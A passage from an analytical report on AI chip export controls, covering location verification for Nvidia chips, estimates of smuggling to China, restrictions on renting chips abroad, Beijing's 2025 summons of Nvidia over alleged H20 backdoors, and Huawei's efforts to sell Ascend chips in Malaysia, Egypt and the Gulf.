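A late or missing answer proves nothing by itself, but the June text would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Smugglers can try to deceive any of these checks, and American prosecutors allege that one group used replica servers to fool inspectors. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that the signal method was also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Companies may still prefer inventories, which they already know how to do.

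### Nvidia's changing position

The chip industry has argued that location checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that Nvidia had said privately in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool.

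Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100s. The trade associations reply that nobody has validated such a system at global scale. That is a fair reason to introduce it in stages, but a weak reason to oppose any requirement, since a system can hardly be validated at that scale before anyone deploys it.

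Nvidia has since built much of the system itself. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025 and generally available since May 2026, is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads data from the chips without changing how they run and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest chip generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The underlying technology can estimate which country a chip is in from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

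In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool from "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Congress was about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how its chips had reached China. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a useful test, but it covers less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

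Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for a customer who refuses. A company can also relax its own requirement when Congress loses interest. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after questioning Nvidia's top lawyer that the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia had announced two days before the questioning that it was creating a chief compliance officer post.

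Smugglers will not install tracking software on chips they have taken to China, but the check can still show that chips are missing. If a customer bought 10,000 chips and only 6,000 report from its data centres, the customer has to explain the other 4,000, and Nvidia can refuse to sell it more.

Location checks on Western chips alone are less of a problem for honest buyers than licensing would be, because a check reveals only roughly where a chip is and can't be used to switch it off. Some buyers will dislike even that, as Chinese officials do, and industry groups have warned of lost sales. But several companies backed the Act in a June 2026 letter and strongly disputed that it would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Neither side has much evidence so far, and Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds was only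 days old at the start of December.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nvidia says the authorities and the press have found only an insignificant amount of diversion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a much larger median estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or reporters had described chips leaving the legal supply chain, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate was mostly a guess, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

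The other method starts with the sellers in China. Reporters had found dozens of them advertising banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker, which gave an estimate of about 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method but is still close to the second method's, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

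Other estimates are in the same range. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. But Epoch AI took part of its model of the sellers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it seems.

Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. In the larger, prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, over $2.5 billion of servers that went to an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers to China, though it alleges that the intermediary sent on most of what it ordered.

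The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the United States and Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of its chips there. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Still, a location check should expose such a gap quickly, without reporters having to compare customs records with a count of servers. The case also shows why it may not be enough for a seller to cut off a customer. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found Malaysian records of Megaspeed importing 17,544 newer Nvidia processors that November.

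### What stopping the smuggling is worth

The 2025 figure matters more for the future than the total, because a check on new exports does little about chips that are already in China. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000 chips, equivalent to 480,000 H100e. Suppose smuggling stayed at that level in 2026, while Huawei made 880,000 H100e of Ascends. Smugglers would then supply

480,000 / (480,000 + 880,000) ≈ 35 percent

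of the two sources combined. At the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for 2025, the share would be 18 percent or 59 percent. Even a check that stopped only half the smuggling would remove about 18 percent of the combined supply, which is a large effect for a cheap measure.

But the Act's final rule would not be due until late 2027, so the shares in 2028 and later are more relevant. Those depend on whether smugglers keep moving the same amount of computing power each year or the same number of chips. If the computing power stays constant while Huawei grows, stopping smugglers matters less each year. If the number of chips stays constant, the smuggled computing power grows as chips improve. At 3.9 H100e per chip, the average for Nvidia's 2026 chips, 280,000 chips would supply 1.1 million H100e, more than twice the 2025 amount. At ten H100e per chip, they would supply 2.8 million. Ten is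 only an illustration, but Nvidia's chips have been improving fast enough to make it worth considering.

The table shows smugglers' share of the combined supply under these assumptions. For Huawei's output, it uses two Epoch AI forecasts: roughly one million H100e in 2028 from Chinese memory alone, and an optimistic 12 to 18 million in 2030.

| Year | Huawei's output | 480,000 H100e smuggled | 280,000 chips at 3.9 H100e | 280,000 chips at 10 H100e |
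|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 35% | 55% | – |
| 2028 | 1 million | 32% | 52% | 74% |
| 2030 | 12–18 million | 3–4% | 6–8% | 13–19% |

Huawei's growth therefore barely weakens the case for location checks before 2028, but could weaken it greatly by 2030. The 2030 row depends on Chinese factories expanding their output of high-bandwidth memory far faster than they have so far. The 2028 row probably understates Huawei's output, since it leaves out chips that use slower memory, such as the 950PR. If those chips doubled Huawei's output, the 480,000 H100e would be 19 percent of the supply rather than 32 percent.

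Location checks also become more valuable as Nvidia pulls further ahead of Huawei, because even a small leak of Nvidia chips then matters more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If one percent of them were smuggled to China, the country would gain as much computing power as Huawei's factories could supply using Chinese memory. Smugglers would not need to divert a larger share than they already have, since the 660,000 H100e they had moved by the end of 2025 was about 3 percent of the world's stock.

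All these shares hold only if the checks work and the lost chips have no substitute. Huawei's Ascend chips are a poor substitute for now, because the company cannot meet existing demand. Chips that China can buy or rent legally are much better substitutes.

### Legal sales

Location checks don't expose a violation when Washington has permitted the sale. In December 2025, Commerce approved licences for Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, a chip with about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Huang said in March 2026 that the first orders were arriving, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. If Commerce licensed 480,000 H200s in a year and Beijing let them in, they would replace all the computing power that smugglers brought in during 2025. Before Washington restricted the weaker H20 in April 2025, China had already legally imported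 enough of them to equal the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

In late 2026, legal sales were not undermining the checks in this way. Nvidia reported in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It earned $2.4 billion in revenue there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, but its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero as of August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

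The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to reopen the market. According to Eastland, it would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Smugglers' customers want these chips most, so a ban on legal sales keeps up demand for smuggled ones. Sales of older chips would have to meet tests, such as not helping an adversary's military. H200s could therefore return to the market if Commerce approved them, and any large sale would reduce what the location checks achieve.

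### Renting chips abroad

Renting is a bigger problem for location checks than legal sales, because a rented chip never leaves its approved site. For several years renting to Chinese companies also appeared to be legal, unlike smuggling. After October 2023, American rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and their data centres sold the computing power to Chinese customers.

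Legal imports and rented chips probably provide much more computing power than smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress forecast that American-designed chips would supply about 5.7 million H100e of the computing power available to China in 2027. If smuggling continued at its 2025 level, smuggled chips would total about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2027. That leaves about 4 million from legal imports and rented chips. The two estimates come from different groups and may not be fully comparable, but location checks could not affect most of the American computing power that Chinese companies were expected to use.

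Commerce acted to restrict the renting of advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Its new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure export law uses for chips. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, and the rule also covers customers in other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

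Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of chips, so a limit of 750 rules them out at any one site. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would be enough to run finished models, but it is a poor way to train a large one. The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that picks what to show people on shopping sites and social media, so some large Chinese internet companies have a legal reason to keep renting.

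Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Suppliers have to ask data centres for this information, and if a data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Location checks could help a little, because the Chip Security Act would let Commerce record the location and end-user of every covered chip abroad, which would show officials where large groups of chips are. The record would show who rents the chips only if Commerce counted tenants as end-users, and tenants can change from week to week.

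The rule may also be open to legal challenge. Commerce used to advise that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had also supported a Remote Access Security Act that would give it the power to regulate rentals, which suggests it once doubted that it already had that power. The AI Overwatch Act's remote access provisions could help settle the question.

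If the rule holds, location checks become more valuable. Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia because it was easier than smuggling will have to choose between scarce Ascends and smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggling grew in 2025 partly because of earlier tightening of the controls, so the 480,000 H100e smuggled that year may be too low a starting point for 2027. A higher one would raise the shares in the table. If courts strike the rule down or Commerce grants licences freely, buyers who lose their smugglers can rent chips instead.

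Supporters of location checks had hoped that Washington could allow freer sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because verification would remove the fear that someone would pass the chips on to China. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such relaxations but does not require any. The November rule introduced licence requirements for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten describes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States, which have to report monthly. A Malaysian company that installs Fleet Intelligence and reports every chip does not qualify, and so far it has not gained easier access in return.

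## China's 2025 challenge to Nvidia's H20 and the loss of the Chinese market

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals to track exported chips. Less than a year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the Chinese market that "we have now dropped to zero". American export bans and Beijing's wish for its own chip industry explain most of the loss. Nvidia had lost much of the market before the tracking bills appeared, and Chinese companies kept trying to buy its chips afterwards. Opponents of one-sided rules can still take the loss as proof of their objection, since the customers had already gone to Huawei when Washington had only talked about tracking.

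### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, but the US government banned it in April 2025. In May, Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced bills to require location checks. The Trump administration lifted the H20 ban in July. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC.

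Beijing's warnings began within days. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security wrote on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let a manufacturer control a device remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for exploring location verification on advanced chips.

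On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. It said American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not name the experts, but supporters of tracking such as Bill Foster had been making similar claims to show that a law requiring it was practical. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor.

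A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Micron's review came two years before the tracking bills, so Beijing didn't need a tracking proposal to act against an American chip company on security grounds.

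Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, which MLex covered on 6 August in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

The dispute continued after the denials. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices for several weeks discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* links the pressure on buyers to an interview in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

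### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. A January rule capped shipments to China at half of what American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It also required the chips to be tested in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff. Sellers had to identify the eventual users and prevent unauthorized remote access. Even so, Tang and Tran's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), cited an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s.

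For months, no H200 chips arrived in China. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

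By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced on 17 November that it had ended these shipments. Washington had released a new export rule the day before, but Beijing had been blocking the trade for much longer. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had already largely refused the deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

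The estimate of a 600,000-chip stockpile comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in China's unofficial market in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. At that price, the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed chips in the three months to October would pay for only 64,000 chips. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sales.

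### What the market figures measure

Nvidia's falling market share is the usual evidence of how much it lost in China, but the published figures count different things. Tom's Hardware is the secondary source for the first four figures in the table, including those from Bernstein and from IDC, a market research firm.

| Period | Nvidia's share in China | Who gave the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
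| Before the controls | 95% | Nvidia | The company's own claim |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein | AI chip market |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC | Chips shipped, 2.2 million of about 4 million |
| Spring 2026 | 0% | Huang | A remark about AI accelerators |
| "Coming years" | About 8% | Bernstein | A forecast |

IDC's figure overstates Nvidia's position because it counts chips without adjusting for their computing power. If the 2.2 million Nvidia chips were no more powerful than H20s on average, they supplied roughly 370,000 H100e. Huawei shipped 812,000 chips, equal to as much as 650,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs. Huawei may therefore have passed Nvidia in legal sales of computing power by 2025, even though it sold far fewer chips. However, shipments into China don't include the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and smuggled chips are easy to miss.

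Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These figures do not show how many of those sales would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, since the whole market was growing and Huawei's prices were rising.

Huang's "zero" also did not last. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales was not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expects to average in 2026. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said around the end of September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he admitted that reliable market data were hard to get.

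In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allowed. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so many of those cards may never arrive. But the order is strong evidence that the largest Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's products more than a year after the backdoor affair.

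### Why Nvidia lost the market

Nvidia's share in China began falling after American export controls started in October 2022, as expected if the controls caused the loss. Taken at face value, the figures put the fall at 29 percentage points by 2024 and another 11 in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the fall to 55 percent therefore came before Congress saw a tracking bill and before Nvidia announced its own location tool in December 2025. The exact split is unreliable because the figures use different measures, but the order of events is clear. The April 2025 ban then kept the H20 off the market for about three months.

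Sales stayed very low even after Washington allowed them again, and Beijing's policy of self-reliance explains this better than bans do. A government that wants its own chip industry will keep foreign chips out where domestic ones are good enough and let some in where they aren't. According to The Information, Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. A policy of self-reliance would produce this division, because Huawei's Ascend chips are much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Tang and Tran also mention reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30. Such a rule guarantees customers for Huawei but does not protect against a backdoor in the foreign chips that make up the other 30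 percent.

Beijing may also have raised the alarm to gain an advantage in trade negotiations. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted the H20 ban. Bargaining might explain why the regulator acted that week. It explains the following year less well, because Washington offered the far better H200 in December 2025 and Beijing still let very few in. Perhaps Chinese negotiators were holding out for something more valuable, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but their own companies were short of computing power while they waited.

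Fear of tracking fits some of the evidence. The regulator cited the American proposals, and officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. The eleven-week gap between the House bill and the summons is also consistent with this explanation, because the H20 was under an American ban for most of that time and Beijing had few new sales to object to.

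But if tracking had been Beijing's main worry, it should have been less concerned about chips without it. Tang and Tran found in February 2026 that Nvidia's location software still appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, yet Beijing was holding up the H200, which, like the H20, belongs to the older Hopper generation. Chinese officials may have suspected that the chips had hidden features, but they told companies to keep using Nvidia hardware abroad, where such features could expose their data just as easily.

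Chinese companies seem to have worried even less. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, even though Nvidia's tracking tool works best on that generation. Companies that seriously expected Washington to watch or disable these machines would have been reluctant to pay so much. The prices show that rumours of backdoors did little to reduce demand, but they are weaker evidence of how buyers would respond to a real lock, because none of these chips came with a feature that the buyer had to leave switched on.

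Xu's explanation for Huawei's success suggests that Chinese buyers might worry more about losing supply than about being tracked. He conceded that Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but said their supply was assured, and that people in China would not accept outsiders deciding whether they could get a product. He emphasized supply even though, as a Huawei executive, he had every reason to play up the danger of American tracking. His point applies more strongly to offline licensing than to location checks, because expiring permits would leave a chip's owner dependent on Washington long after delivery.

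### Nvidia's argument about trust

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that a kill switch or backdoor in a chip creates a single point of failure. He said anyone who discovers how to use it, including a hostile government, can attack every chip that has it, and the owner cannot remove it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He wrote that the mere existence of such features would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption scheme of the 1990s, as a precedent. He did not object to diagnostic and monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

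Nvidia had an interest in saying this, since it was trying to keep its Chinese customers and discourage Congress from passing a law. But the security argument is sound for a remote shutdown command, though much weaker for a location check, which cannot switch a chip off. Reber was also criticizing secret features, whereas a legal requirement would be public. A check can still have security flaws, but outside researchers could look for them.

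Reber's insistence on consent has held up less well, because Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, compared this requirement with the company's earlier assurance that "We don't install secret tracking devices". The requirement is consistent with that assurance, because customers install the software themselves and its code is open. But a customer who has to accept monitoring to become an official partner has not consented in the way Reber described, and Chinese officials can now point to a working tool, whereas in 2025 they could point only to proposals.

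The usual reply to Nvidia is that China would replace foreign chips whether or not they had tracking features. Tang and Tran largely support this. They found no sign that permission to buy the H200 was changing China's push for its own chips, and thought China might use the imports temporarily while its own factories expanded. Huang himself blamed the loss of the market on American export policy, which he said had "already largely backfired". He was arguing against the bans, which would have driven customers to Huawei even if nobody had proposed a location check.

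But Tang and Tran also warn that each added layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which China still relies on American chips. That seems right, and it is the part of the objection this episode supports. The tracking proposals gave Beijing a public justification for telling companies to avoid the H20, and may have strengthened the officials who wanted to move faster. The April ban must have caused part of the 11-point drop between 2024 and 2025, and even if the backdoor affair had caused all of it, that would account for little more than a quarter of Nvidia's losses up to then.

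The harm from losing the Chinese market also depends on what the mechanisms are for. A location check meant to catch smugglers remains nearly as useful if China refuses legal imports. The loss is more serious for an agreement to limit AI training, because an American-designed mechanism might eventually help verify compliance on legal Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, but not on the Ascend chips that replace them.

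The episode is a poor guide to how buyers in other countries would behave, because the Chinese government could stop Nvidia's chips at the border. Elsewhere, a switch to Huawei would depend more on customers' preferences and on whether Huawei, already short of chips for China, had any to sell them. Xu said Huawei had no plans for now to expand abroad beyond a limited number of customers.

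## Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend chips in Malaysia, the Gulf and other third countries

Huawei has been offering Ascend chips to buyers outside China since 2025, but as of late August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). Malaysia, Egypt, Thailand and the Gulf states can in principle buy from either side, so new governance features on Western-designed chips could drive away the most customers there. For now these countries have little to switch to, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for China. The known offers are also no evidence of how buyers would react to a governance feature, because the US government had not yet required one on the Nvidia chips they could have bought instead.

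### The offers of 2025 and 2026

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI system on Ascend servers, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry later said the project was a private venture that the government had not endorsed. The most likely reason for the reversal is American pressure, as Washington had warned the world against using Ascend chips six days before the announcement.

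In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It had only a couple of thousand processors to offer, according to Stan, and they were its second-best model because Huawei was making too few of the better 910C. No completed sale followed. Huawei also promoted its newer Ascend 950 chips at an event in South Korea, and the head of its Latin American cloud business has said the company is studying whether to sell them in that region.

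The most detailed known offer is Huawei's bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, which Bloomberg uncovered in August 2026. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them, and set out a 12-month schedule. The data centres were for military and surveillance use, according to 최 in *中화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions, proposed a system that would use Egypt's population database to help recognize people and vehicles.

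Xi Jinping visited Cairo a week later, but the two governments signed no concrete agreements on AI. On 9 September Egypt's communications minister announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, according to Arab News' *Egypt moves to build $1bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech*. The first phase will cost $200 million over three years. A quarter of that would buy 1,250 Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each. By comparison, Stan puts Huawei's whole offer at the equivalent of a few hundred top Nvidia chips.

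The Nvidia centre may be unrelated to the contract Huawei bid for, so its announcement doesn't mean Huawei lost. Egypt is also preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on training and computing, while keeping its arrangements with Huawei and several American companies, according to iAfrica's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*. A government in this position gains from keeping both suppliers interested, and a Huawei bid can help it get a better offer from Washington even if it never buys Ascend chips.

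Malaysia returned to the idea in September 2026. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report, says the government was leaning towards 910Cs for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give it more control over national data. No deal had been signed, and the number of chips was unclear. If they cost $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, the budget would buy about 24,700, equivalent to 20,000 H100s. The real number would be lower because the budget also has to pay for everything else the project needs.

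Even at that size, the Malaysian project would use less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 35 million H100e that chip designers worldwide will produce in 2026. The Egyptian bid is worth about 1,000 H100e. Neither deal would noticeably reduce the coverage of a regime that bound every American chip designer. A Malaysian purchase would matter mainly as a precedent, because it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones.

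### Washington's warning and its rival offers

In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of American rules on foreign-made chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that such a breach has occurred. On this reasoning, a Malaysian company that runs 910Cs in Kuala Lumpur could face American fines, prosecution or a ban on buying American technology.

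The department first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American rules, but soon softened this to a warning about the risks. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) points out that no government has yet openly defied the guidance. Washington would struggle to punish a foreign ministry, but could much more easily cut off the company that operates the ministry's servers.

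Malaysia has a lot to lose from such a dispute. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The 2 billion ringgit project is 1.6 percent of that, and many of the large data centres belong to American companies or depend on American chips. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November that Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the relevant country set. He was talking about Nvidia chips, but Malaysia is negotiating with Washington over those and so has a strong reason not to provoke it over Huawei's.

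Washington also tries to offer foreign buyers a better alternative. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, servers, models, applications and security for foreign customers. The government can back selected packages with loans and guarantees. The State Department took a similar approach in Egypt, where it tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. As of September there was no public record that the companies had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal offer, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*.

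American licensing works against this effort. Under the November rule, Malaysian and Thai companies need a licence to buy advanced American chips. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), an analyst at RHB Investment Bank said cloud providers might respond by buying from more than one supplier. The second supplier could be AMD, whose chips need the same licences. But for a Malaysian ministry that wants its own machines, the risk that Washington will refuse a licence is a better reason to consider Huawei than a feature that reports which country the chips are in.

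### Why Huawei has few chips to export

Ascend chips are in short supply in China, so each one Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. Eric Xu said in Shanghai on 17 September 2026 that this shortage was why Huawei was not expanding abroad on a large scale. He said it supplied limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong, which he did not name, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. If he was right, some Ascends had already left China, perhaps in sales too small or discreet for reporters to confirm.

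Orders within China are much larger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is 80 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt and half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, less than two weeks before the news that Malaysia was considering it, as Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

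Huawei still has reasons to export a few Ascend chips. It leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and one completed data centre would give it a working example to show later customers. Beijing could find chips for Egypt or Malaysia even during a shortage if it cared enough about setting a precedent. A few thousand chips would be easy to spare, but meeting third countries' ordinary demand would mean cutting off large Chinese companies.

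In its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI assumes that every Ascend belongs to a Chinese customer, because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. It stated this assumption in April 2026, before the news from Egypt and Malaysia. The assumption would still be a good approximation if both deals went ahead at the sizes calculated above, since together they would take about 2.4 percent of the computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

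### What a buyer gets for the money

A third country that could get Ascends would have to compare them with Nvidia's chips. The table compares Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300, using Epoch AI's assumed prices. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies, so the middle column shows the comparison if the assumed $20,000 price predates that increase. The memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The B300's computing figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that it is almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

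| For each $1,000 spent | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $32,000 | B300 at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Memory size, gigabytes | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit operations per second, trillions | 100 | 63 | about 340 |

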